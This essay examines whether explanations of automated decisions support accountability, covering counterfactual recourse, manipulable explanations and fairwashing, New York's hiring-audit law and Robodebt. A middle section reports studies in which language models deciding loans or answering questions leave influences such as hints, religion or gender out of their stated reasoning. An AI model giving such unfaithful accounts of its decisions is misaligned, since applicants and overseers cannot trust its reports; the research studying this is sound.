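Fokkema and colleagues ask what happens to a lender's accuracy when many people follow counterfactuals. Suppose a lender refuses 100 applicants who each have a 10 per cent chance of repaying. About 10 of them would have repaid, so about 10 of the refusals are mistakes. All 100 then make the smallest change that gets them approved, which puts them at the lender's threshold. If that threshold minimises mistakes, people at the threshold have a 50 per cent chance of repaying.

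In the best case, following the advice raises each person's chance of repaying to 50 per cent. The lender approves all 100, and about 50 default. In the worst case, the advice changes only their data, and about 90 default. The number of mistakes goes up either way, because counterfactuals move people from a region where the model's predictions are fairly certain to one where they are least certain. Fokkema and colleagues prove that this always happens when the original model is as accurate as possible and people move exactly to the threshold.

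Fokkema and colleagues also tested ten models on US census data with three methods for generating counterfactuals, including that of Wachter and colleagues. They assumed that everyone the model rejected would follow the advice and that doing so would really improve their prospects. The average error rate rose in 28 of the 30 combinations, though not always by a clear margin. With Wachter and colleagues' method, it rose from 16 to 38 per cent for the largest neural networks, but fell from 15 to 5 per cent for one model that combines decision trees. Because no real people followed the advice, Fokkema and colleagues used another model to estimate how outcomes would have changed.

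They conclude that recourse is not reliably beneficial and that researchers should rethink it. This seems too strong for the best case. Before the advice, about 10 of the 100 applicants would have repaid a loan, and none of them got one. Afterwards, all 100 have loans, and about 50 repay while the other 50 default. The defaults harm the borrowers as well as the lender, but a count of mistakes leaves out most of what the successful borrowers gained. The result is a stronger argument against advising people to make the smallest possible change. If the advice really improves people's prospects, a larger change would lead to fewer defaults and be more likely to survive retraining, though it would again require more from the applicant.

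A lender might also respond by raising its pass mark. If it knows that people will follow its advice when they are no more than 0.6 points short, it could raise the mark from 1.5 to 2.1. Applicants who score between 1.5 and 2.1, whom it would previously have approved, now have to improve first, while those below 1.5 give up. The same people get loans as before. If the changes make them more likely to repay, the lender gets safer borrowers. If not, the applicants who had to improve have gone to extra trouble for nothing. An applicant who receives a counterfactual cannot tell whether the lender has done this.

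### A promise to honour the explanation

Wachter and colleagues suggest two ways to protect people from changes in a model. A lender could use the old model to assess each applicant's next application. Or it could agree by contract to approve anyone who meets the terms of their counterfactual within a certain period.

The two remedies protect people from different things. If the pass mark rises to 1.6, either would help an applicant who gets a raise to £45,000 and stays at the same address. If the applicant moves to another city for the job, a lender using a frozen model would still refuse them, because they score 1.4 under the old rules. A contract that mentioned only income would oblige the lender to approve them. The lender would probably add that the applicant's other details must stay the same, which would at least warn the applicant before they moved.

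A contract would make the lender answerable for its explanation in Bovens's sense. An applicant who reached £45,000 and was refused again could take the lender to court, and the court could question the lender and order it to pay compensation. Without a contract, the applicant would have little to complain about, because the explanation was true of the model the lender used at the time. A contract would also give the lender a reason to check that its explanations were correct before sending them.

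It would also be fairer for the lender to bear the risk of changes to its own model. Applicants don't know what the lender plans to change, and could protect themselves only by aiming for a much higher income. The lender knows when it will retrain the model and can limit its risk by setting an expiry date.

But lenders would have good reasons to make such promises carefully, or not at all. If defaults rose across the market, a lender might have to keep its promise to people it now considered too risky. To guard against this, it might quote £55,000 instead of £45,000, which would reduce its own risk but make approval harder for the applicant to get. Or it might promise approval only for changes that really make people more likely to repay, which would be welcome because it would discourage lenders from giving advice that improves only the score. A lender could also decline to promise anything,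 since the EU's Court of Justice requires companies to explain automated decisions but not to help people get a better one.

Even if the lender kept its promise, that would not make it answer for the original refusal. The applicant in the listed district could earn £45,000, apply again and get the loan. But they would still have had to earn £7,500 more than their neighbour across the boundary, and a court enforcing the contract would have no reason to examine that difference.

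## Whether an explanation can be checked against the model

An explanation supports accountability only if it correctly describes what produced the decision. The explanation usually comes from the lender, whose conduct is in question. An applicant with no contract has only the lender's word that an income of £45,000 would have been enough to get the loan.

A lender can mislead an applicant by accident. Suppose its search for the income needed for approval stopped too early and returned £41,875, which is too low. The lender would believe its own letter, but the applicant could spend a year reaching that income and still be refused.

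A letter can also be true but selective. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group for no good reason. The bank tells a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan with double the income, but not that they would also have got it if they had belonged to the favoured group. The applicant in the listed district is in a similar position, although that lender may not have intended to hide anything.

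Finally, a lender might send an explanation it knows is false, or build its model so that a standard explanation method gives misleading results. An applicant could not tell from the letter whether the lender was mistaken, selective or dishonest. CK had an unusual advantage because the credit agency had contradicted itself.

### Models and explanations designed to mislead

Wachter and colleagues' search can get stuck before it finds the closest counterfactual. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, showed that a dishonest designer could exploit this. They trained neural networks on which the search normally ended at a distant counterfactual, but ended at a much closer one if it started from slightly altered data. In their illustration, changing a man's age by half a year was enough. A lender could make that alteration only for men, giving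 them easier routes to a loan. An auditor who ran the search on unaltered data would find that men and women needed changes of about the same size.

Slack and colleagues tested this with four search methods, including DiCE, on data about German borrowers and about violent crime in American communities. In the crime data, they compared majority-black communities with the rest. Under Wachter and colleagues' method, the average distance to a low-risk prediction was 35.7 for majority-black communities and 35.3 for the others, so the network looked fair. After the small alteration, the distance for the other communities fell to 1.8, a factor of about 20. In the other seven combinations of method and dataset, it fell by a factor of between about 2 and 4.5. The manipulated networks lost at most 3.3 percentage points of accuracy, so checking accuracy would not necessarily reveal the manipulation.

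The disguise did not always work well. With DiCE, the average distances in the crime data were 49.6 and 42.6, a gap that might make an auditor suspicious. The designer also has to know which search method the auditor will use. When Slack and colleagues started the search from Wachter and colleagues with randomly altered data, the advantage shrank from a factor of 20 to 1.2. Smaller models and fewer inputs also made manipulation harder. An exact search, like those Khouna and colleagues study for decision trees, can't get stuck in this way, so it should be a better defence where it is practical.

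A company could also leave its model unchanged and present a simpler one as the explanation. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) use the title word to mean creating the false impression that a model is fair. They trained black-box models on American census data and on ProPublica's data about reoffending, then looked for short lists of if-then rules that usually agreed with the black box but treated two groups more equally. They measured unfairness as the difference in how often each group received a given prediction.

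| Prediction | Gap under the black box | Gap under the rule list | Cases in which the two agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by gender | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Reoffending, by race | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

Misleading one person at a time was even easier, because the rules only had to match the black box's result for the person complaining. The researchers tried this for 2,634 women who had received an unfavourable income prediction from the black box. For every one, they found a rule list that matched her result and showed no gap among people with similar data.

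The rules about reoffending disagreed with the black box in a quarter of cases, but a defendant who saw only one result could not discover this without access to both models. In a follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that misleading rules could also account for later decisions about other people and could be used to explain other black boxes. They expect such rules to be hard to detect in practice.

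These experiments show what a dishonest company could do, but they are not evidence that lenders do it. It would be simpler for a lender that wants to avoid complaints to choose a convenient explanation from among the true ones.

### Explanations from an opponent

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this freedom to choose makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for disputes. They distinguish cooperative situations, such as engineers looking for faults in their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a customer contesting a refusal. In a dispute, their argument runs as follows:

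1. An explanation helps someone contest a decision or do better next time only if it is true.
2. The company expects people to use its explanation against it, so it prefers one that gives them nothing to contest.
3. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Different methods describe different aspects of it, and none of them is the correct one.
4. The company can therefore choose whichever explanation suits it, and an outsider has no standard by which to object.

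In their experiments on a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person, which gives a company many explanations to choose from. The company can also influence its explanations by choosing among equally good models. On the same data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals for one type of model also worked for another, even though both models had made the same decision about the person. On breast cancer data, one model had many counterfactuals that changed a single input, while another with similar accuracy had none.

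Other kinds of explanation have the same problem. SHAP compares a person with a reference group. In an example from Bordt and colleagues, changing the group moved almost all of the weight from one input to another. They also found that SHAP explanations of a cancer classifier with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to tell apart from explanations of the same type of classifier trained on random labels. An explanation can therefore look reasonable even when the model has learned nothing useful.

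This is a strong argument against letting the company choose the explanation, but a weaker one against counterfactuals in general. Each counterfactual is a claim about the model that is either true or false, such as that the lender's model would have approved the applicant at £45,000. If applicants choose the questions, as Huang and Grote propose, the company loses most of its freedom to select, though someone still has to check its answers.

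Bordt and colleagues expected interpretable models to be less open to manipulation, but they knew of no research that had tested this in a dispute. If the lender published its formula, the applicant could recalculate their score of 0.9, but they would still have to trust that the lender had used that formula.

### What one person can detect

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, prove that nobody can detect a lie from a single explanation. They compare a company that lies about its decisions to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their white shoes. The person at the door can check that they are wearing white shoes and were refused, but not whether the bouncer refuses everyone in white shoes.

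If a model uses a forbidden input to refuse someone, there is always another rule that refuses the same person using only permitted inputs. Exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules based on permitted inputs refuse that person, because each rule that does has an opposite that accepts them. The company can explain one of the rules that refuse the person instead of its real model, and nothing the person knows will contradict it.

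Comparing cases can expose the lie. If the bouncer blames white shoes for a refusal but admits somebody else wearing them, the shoes cannot be the whole reason. Le Merrer and Trédan show that every model that depends on a forbidden input gives different results to at least one pair of people who match on all the permitted inputs.

Finding a pair can take many attempts. The researchers trained 30 neural networks on the German credit data, then replaced four inputs in people's profiles with those of other people in the data: employment details, sex and marital status, age, and foreigner status. Fewer than 5 per cent of the decisions changed. They calculate that a tester would need 160 pairs to be 99 per cent confident that a model did not use any of these inputs, and 2,555 to rule out just sex and marital status.

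These numbers are high partly because the networks depended so little on those inputs. Stronger discrimination would be easier to detect. But a real applicant could not run such a test without submitting false applications, and a company can block anyone who sends too many queries.

### When a language model explains itself

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can both decide a case and write the explanation. A lender could give one an application, ask for a decision with reasons, and forward the fluent paragraph it produces to the applicant. The lender might do this honestly, without knowing whether the paragraph describes what produced the decision.

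Researchers often test such explanations by adding a misleading hint to a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Anthropic used this kind of test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) applies it to 12 reasoning models, which write working text before they give a visible answer. In the 10,506 cases where a hint influenced the answer, the models mentioned it only in the working text 55.4 per cent of the time and in neither text 11.8 per cent of the time. The visible answer mentioned the hint in only about a third of these cases, so a lender that forwarded just the answer would usually leave out a factor that had affected it.

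Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, asked seven language models to decide loan applications, job applications and university admissions. For each case they produced two versions that differed in one attribute, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of their writing, and looked for attributes that shifted decisions in one direction. They called an attribute unstated if the model's reasoning cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

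All seven models had unstated influences of this kind. In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants with a majority religion. When the religion changed its decision, it cited religion in its reasoning only 12.4 per cent of the time. In one pair of applications with the same debt-to-income ratio, it treated the ratio as a decisive problem in one and as a problem outweighed by good credit in the other. Five models favoured women in the loan test, and two favoured applications written in a formal tone.

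The effects were small, mostly between 2 and 6 percentage points, and Arcuschin and colleagues caution that changing one attribute can unintentionally change others. For this reason, they discarded 42 per cent of the attributes they had planned to test. Still, either paragraph about the debt ratio would have seemed a good explanation to the person who received it.

Language models can also write counterfactuals about their own decisions, though not very well. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Mayne, Kearns and colleagues gave seven models simple prediction tasks with two to four inputs. They asked each model about every possible combination of inputs to find exactly where its answer changed. They then asked the model what would have changed each answer, and tested its reply in a new conversation.

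Without further instructions, the models usually suggested changes that worked but were far too large. OpenAI's o3 always suggested changes that worked, but on a task about house prices they were larger than necessary by an average of 42 per cent of the distance between the two most different houses in the data. When asked what would have made a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible house in 46 per cent of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models tended to suggest changes that were too small. On a task about incomes, the average share of suggestions that worked fell from 97 per cent to 36 per cent.

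A lender that relied on such a model might tell one applicant that an income of £200,000 would have been enough and another that £41,000 would have been. The first statement would be true but nearly useless, and the second would be false. This is a reason not to let the model write counterfactuals unaided, but the lender could still use a separate search that tries different inputs and records the model's decisions.

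### Evidence that the explanations are informative

A later study by some of the same researchers is more favourable. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that an explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five other language models saw a model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, once with its explanation and once without. The researchers scored the explanations with this formula:

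(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raised accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, it would remove a third of the errors and score about 33 per cent (0.1 / 0.3). The actual scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by a different model that had given the same answer. The advantage was only 2 to 4 percentage points, but it suggests that the explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider could not guess.

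Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. The rate was 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

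These results are compatible with those of Arcuschin and colleagues, because an explanation can describe the main factors well enough to improve predictions and still omit a small effect of religion or gender. The omitted effect may be the one that matters to someone trying to prove discrimination. The 2026 study did not test models that had a reason to mislead. Developers have since released newer models, so the exact rates may have changed.

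### Ways of checking an explanation

The most direct way to check a counterfactual is to run the model again on the altered data. If someone enters an income of £45,000 and the lender's model still refuses the applicant, the explanation is wrong. If the model approves them, the explanation is true, but it may still be selective.

One run may not be enough to check a language model's explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. Suppose a model approved an application in 40 of 100 runs with an income of £30,000, and in 70 of 100 with £45,000. The lender could truthfully say only that a higher income would have made approval more likely. The tester would also have to repeat the lender's exact instructions, including any request for an explanation, because such a request can make the model's predictions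 less accurate.

Randomness does not account for most of the misleading explanations, however. Mayne and colleagues calculated that an observer who always predicted a model's most common answer would score 78 per cent for one model and 91 per cent for another. The models' explanations scored about 35 per cent.

Applicants could also compare their explanations. The applicant in the listed district and the neighbour across the boundary could then discover that they faced different requirements. But few people know someone whose circumstances match their own closely enough, and a small group could not detect an effect like the one Arcuschin and colleagues found for religion, which took 2,500 loan applications to measure. Comparison would also fail if the lender gave everyone false but consistent explanations.

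To repeat a decision and check its explanation later, an examiner needs records of the data the lender used, the version of the model and the explanation the lender sent. For a language model, the examiner also needs the instructions, the settings and any working text. The working text often mentions influences that the visible answer leaves out, but it is also written by the model, and in the study of hints it sometimes omitted the influence too. The lender keeps these records itself, and Bordt and colleagues worry that extensive documentation could make a system appear objective without helping anyone judge it.

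A regulator with access to the model would not have to rely on the lender's account. Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations become useless once an examiner can submit cases of their own choosing and see the results, because the examiner can then test the decisions directly. This goes a little too far. A regulator can test for discrimination without explanations, but an applicant needs one to decide whether to complain, and the regulator may need complaints to know where to look. Still, the argument does mean that a regulator should test the lender's explanation before relying on it.

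The regulator would have to check that the lender had given it access to the model that made the decisions. It could run past applicants' data through the model and compare the results with the letters they received, since the lender cannot alter letters it has already sent. It could also ask for the code and training data, but examining them properly takes skilled staff and a lot of time. Even then, Bordt and colleagues say, an examiner could rarely prove that the lender should have chosen a different model or explanation method.

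Direct tests can also miss influences on a decision. Arcuschin and colleagues checked their method on a language model they had secretly instructed to be biased, and the method found 34 of the 40 biases. It can detect an attribute's influence only if a person or another language model selects that attribute for testing. A regulator that varied every applicant's gender, race and religion but never their address would not find the deduction for living in a listed district.

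## Why disclosure often has no consequences

Even an accurate explanation changes nothing unless somebody uses it. D&B sent CK nothing further even after a final ruling that it owed her an explanation. Busuioc and most other scholars accept that transparency is not enough for accountability. Yet legislators sometimes require organisations to publish information but give people few ways to act on it.

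### Ten limitations of transparency

In *Seeing without knowing* (2016), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford question whether seeing a system is enough to know how it works and govern it. They list ten limitations of transparency, nine of which are ways disclosure can fail because nobody sees the important information, nobody understands it, or nobody can act on it.

Four of the limitations concern what people get to see. An organisation can release so much material that the important part is hard to find. A debate about whether to be open or secret can distract people from what to release and to whom. Disclosure can harm people, for example by exposing a vulnerable group's private data, so an organisation may have a good reason to hold something back. Models also change, so a description published in January may not fit the model that makes a decision in June.

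Disclosure can also have no consequences because people don't understand what is disclosed. Someone can look at code without knowing what it will do, and some systems are too complex for even their builders to understand. Professionals such as auditors also influence what counts as a proper disclosure and who is qualified to interpret it, so everyone else depends on their interpretation.

People may learn about a wrong but have no power to stop it, which can make them more cynical. Transparency can also rely on each person, as a consumer, to find the information, interpret it and make a better choice alone. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) adds that this can shift responsibility onto users and give them a false sense of power.

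The tenth limitation, that transparency does not necessarily build trust, is a separate matter. In several of the experiments described earlier, explanations did increase trust, whether or not people understood them.

Ananny and Crawford's list is useful for working out why a disclosure failed, but it is not evidence of how often disclosures fail. The best place to look for that evidence is research on government corruption, where political scientists have studied the effects of openness for much longer.

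### What has to follow disclosure

*Transparency and Corruption* (Lindstedt and Naurin, 2005) distinguishes transparency, publicity and accountability, which people often treat as the same thing. Transparency means that information is available to anyone who looks for it, publicity means that many people have taken it in, and accountability means that someone imposes a sanction for misconduct.

They assume that an official will take a bribe if:

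BC > PrA × CA

Here BC is the benefit of the corrupt act, PrA is the probability of being held accountable, and CA is the cost to the official if that happens. Suppose a bribe is worth $1,000 and the penalty would cost the official $20,000. The official will take the bribe unless the chance of a penalty is at least 5 per cent. Opening the government's files could raise that chance, but only if somebody reads them and a court or the voters then act. If the chance stays at 1 per cent, the expected penalty is only $200.

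Lindstedt and Naurin tested this idea by comparing 107 countries. They used press freedom as a measure of transparency, education as a condition for publicity, and free and fair elections as a means of accountability. Press freedom was associated with much less corruption in countries with relatively high levels of education and electoral democracy. In less democratic countries with low levels of education, its effect was minimal and not statistically significant.

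An earlier study by Brunetti and Weder implied that Nigeria, then 108th in the corruption ranking, could reduce its corruption to the level of Belgium, in 26th place, by making its press as free as Norway's. Lindstedt and Naurin took account of Nigeria's weak elections and estimated that it would reach only the level of Albania, in 81st place. That estimate was so uncertain that they could not be confident Nigeria's ranking would change at all.

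A comparison of countries cannot show that press freedom causes the difference, and the corruption indexes measure perceived corruption. Lenders and employers also don't stand for election, so any penalty would have to come from a court, a regulator or their customers. But the basic point still applies to them, because an employer that expects no penalty has little reason to fear publishing bad results.

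Lindstedt and Naurin also found in *Transparency Is Not Enough* (2010) that transparency was less effective when officials released the information themselves than when it came from a source they did not control, such as a free press. This matters for algorithms because most rules about them rely on the organisation to describe its own system.

The Living Library, a digest of research on governance, summarises a study that tested the effects of transparency in two randomised controlled trials in a developing democracy. Transparency significantly affected almost none of the outcomes the researchers measured, although it could lead to some limited oversight when it exposed corruption.

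Fox (2007) argues in *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* that exposure may not be enough, because transparency works through shame and some people and institutions are shameless. Fox distinguishes clear transparency, which reveals how an institution really behaves, from opaque transparency, which does not. He also distinguishes soft accountability, where an institution has to answer questions, from hard accountability, where it can face sanctions. A company that posts vague fairness principles on its website offers opaque transparency and neither kind of accountability.

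### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried to regulate hiring software mainly through disclosure. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to have an independent auditor test the tools every year for race and gender bias. Employers must publish the results and tell applicants that they use such a tool.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 35 / 50, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool.

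The law's supporters expected pressure to come from applicants, who could avoid employers with biased tools, and from the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which could investigate. An EEOC investigation became less likely in April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give lower priority to cases based on unequal results, though applicants can still sue.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports what happened in the law's first months. In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After the researchers had checked the students' findings and written to the employers, the totals were:

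| | Employers | Audits | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice that complied with the law as the researchers understood it. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

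Nobody can tell whether the roughly 95 per cent of employers without a published audit broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer without a published audit might be breaking the law, or might not use such a tool at all. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to them, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

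The audits that employers published look suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer in New York had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though the researchers do not know why.

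Employers have a financial reason to keep bad results private. The researchers put the maximum fine for not disclosing them at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. An employer with a biased tool may therefore be better off breaking the disclosure rule than publishing evidence that could be used to sue it.

The published audits were not much use to applicants either. The students often ran out of time before they found anything, and described the search as frustrating. Some employers put the audit in their website's footer, and others among privacy notices and diversity statements. None of the audits explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. *New Research*, a summary by Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the study, concludes that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the audits.

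Even a specialist would have trouble comparing the audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also allow employers to leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data. This avoids unreliable figures, but it removed a fifth of the ratios, mostly those for indigenous groups.

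### How the city enforced the law

The number of published audits grew slowly. A public tracker listed 25 companies by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the department had found one possible violation, and the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 more that it had missed.

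The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, according to a summary of the Comptroller's findings reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). These were the employers it most needed to find, but it relied mainly on complaints, and applicants who do not know that software screened them have no reason to complain.

Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has since committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. It predicts stronger enforcement, as does DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Both articles come from firms that advise employers, and employers are more likely to pay for advice if they expect to be investigated. The department's promise to enforce the law is also not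 evidence that more employers are obeying it.

Current law may limit what the department can do. According to *Null Compliance*, it cannot investigate proactively, and applicants cannot sue an employer for failing to publish an audit. Better handling of complaints would help people who already suspect something. To reach those who don't, the city would probably need to require every large employer to declare whether it uses these tools, including employers that think they are exempt.

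The law has had some effect. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City to comply, though it used them elsewhere. Applicants benefited only if the people who replaced the software were fairer, and the law does not require anyone to measure that.

### Robodebt

Under New York's law, people still did not know which employers used software or how it worked. In Australia, people understood the calculation behind a government scheme within months of its expansion, but the scheme continued for almost three more years.

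The government used the scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual totals from employers. The government divided a person's annual income evenly across the year and compared the result with what they had reported. If the person could not show that the average was wrong, the government could demand money back.

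Suppose someone was unemployed and received benefits for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then earned A$2,000 in each of the other 13. Their income for the year was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation would assume they earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they had truthfully reported earning nothing. They would appear to owe money even though they had received exactly what the law allowed.

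Nobody needs a computer scientist to find the mistake. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, established how many people had known about the problem and when:

| Date | What people knew | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advised that the proposed use of averaging did not fit social security law | Ministers approved the scheme in 2015 |
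| Around January 2017 | Recipients, journalists and welfare groups were publicly explaining the error | The government defended the scheme |
| From March 2017 | Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt | The government did not appeal and continued to use averaging |
| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the scheme's procedures but did not settle whether it was lawful | The government improved its letters and website |
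| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice concluded that the scheme was unlawful | The department never obtained a final version |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached the same conclusion | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

In Carney's rulings, a qualified forum understood the calculation and decided in favour of the people who had challenged their debts. But each ruling applied only to one person's debt, and the tribunal did not publish decisions of this kind. By not appealing, the government avoided a public ruling from a higher body that would have affected everyone else.

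The government faced consequences when lawyers took the issue to a court whose decisions were public. Victoria Legal Aid brought a case in the Federal Court for Deanna Amato, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. A class action followed, and when the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

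Robodebt is a serious counterexample to the view that understandable models prevent this kind of harm, because its formula was about as simple as Rudin could want. A counterfactual explanation would not have exposed the legal problem either, since it would only have given a lower annual income at which the person would have owed nothing.

Secrecy still did damage. The government kept its legal advice from the public, and the royal commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman. If welfare groups had been able to read the 2014 advice in January 2017, they could have gone to court with much better evidence. That advice, a few pages by government lawyers, would have been the most useful document to disclose. A law that required the government to publish its code, but not its legal basis for using it, would not have made the advice public.

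### Public registers

Some governments now publish registers of the algorithms they use. A register could address one of New York's problems, because people could find out that a system exists without having to suspect it first, but only if the system is listed.

The UK created its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 and made it mandatory for central government departments in February 2024. In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained that the government had published only 33 records by January. The rule has exemptions, including one for national security.

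The Netherlands launched a national register in December 2022. It has many more entries than the British one, but participation was voluntary at first. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 government organisations had told it about 433 AI systems, of which about 5 per cent were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using.

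Another New York City law, Local Law 35, requires the city to publish an annual list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use. In Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026), a city spokesperson says that the March 2026 list had a record number of tools. But the city still relies on agencies to report their own tools, so a longer list could mean that they are reporting more fully or just that they are using more AI.

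There is much less evidence about who reads these registers, or whether an entry has ever led an agency to change a decision. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen criticised the early city registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki as "ethics theater", partly because a short list of selected systems could make a city's use of AI seem harmless. Their warning is fair for a register with few entries, but a fuller one might be harder to dismiss.

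Outsiders can also obtain important facts that an organisation has not chosen to release. In 2024 the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, used a freedom of information request to obtain an internal assessment of a model that flagged possible fraud in claims for welfare advances. The assessment had found significant differences in how the model treated people of different ages and nationalities. The Department for Work and Pensions did not publish that finding voluntarily. Lindstedt and Naurin observed this difference between information an organisation releases and information that someone else gets out of it.

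### Is transparency to blame?

Supporters of transparency could reply that none of these cases was a fair test. New York let employers decide whether the law applied to them. Australia hid its legal advice, and the Dutch register left out most of the AI systems that the auditors counted. On this view, the remedy might be better disclosures and stronger forums.

Two papers support this reply. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, meaning people interested enough to examine it and able to understand what they find. They do not conclude that organisations should keep their algorithms secret. Zúñiga (2018), in *Does more transparency improve accountability?*, reviews studies of government and finds that accountability requires transparency in some cases, and that the connection depends on whether someone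 has designed the two to work together.

The evidence on corruption is also more favourable than the two trials suggest. *To Know Is To Act?* (Schnell, 2023) finds that citizens react to information about corruption, even in countries where corruption is common and institutions are weak. It also cites a recent meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) that confirmed a consistent association between transparency and lower corruption.

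The reply is a persuasive defence of the modest claim that transparency helps, but anyone who makes it gives up the claim that transparency is sufficient. If disclosure works only when a forum can punish someone, legislators who want results have to create that forum too. The reply could also be used to explain away every failure, because whenever a disclosure has no effect, a supporter can say that the audience was not critical enough. To be convincing, supporters need cases in which people used a disclosure to get something corrected.

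### Disclosures that led to corrections

Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When the state cut some of the budgets, it at first refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. The people affected sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union, and a federal court made the state disclose its method. Experts found serious flaws in the data and statistics behind it. In 2016, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the court held that the method violated due process.

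Without seeing the formula, the plaintiffs could have shown that their budgets had fallen but not that the calculation was unreliable. They also had lawyers, experts and a judge who could order the state to change its method, which is more than most people who receive an explanation have.

Affected people have sometimes produced the information themselves. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, originally had no way to warn one another about clients who treated them badly. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) describes how a tool called Turkopticon showed workers how clients behaved, and how workers used it to act together to get better jobs. No regulator was involved, but workers could penalise bad clients by refusing to work for them, whereas someone on welfare cannot switch to another government.

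The quickest correction came in England in 2020, after the government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. The regulator, Ofqual, used a model to adjust the grades teachers had proposed, and published a long technical report on 13 August, the day students received their A-level results. The model had lowered about 39 per cent of the proposed grades. After protests across the country, the government abandoned the model's grades on 17 August.

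It is hard to say how much the technical report contributed. Students didn't need to read about the model to see that they had lost a university place. But the report helped critics explain why private schools had done well. The model relied more on teachers' proposed grades in small classes, which are more common in those schools. This explanation gave the protesters an argument about unfairness to add to thousands of individual complaints.

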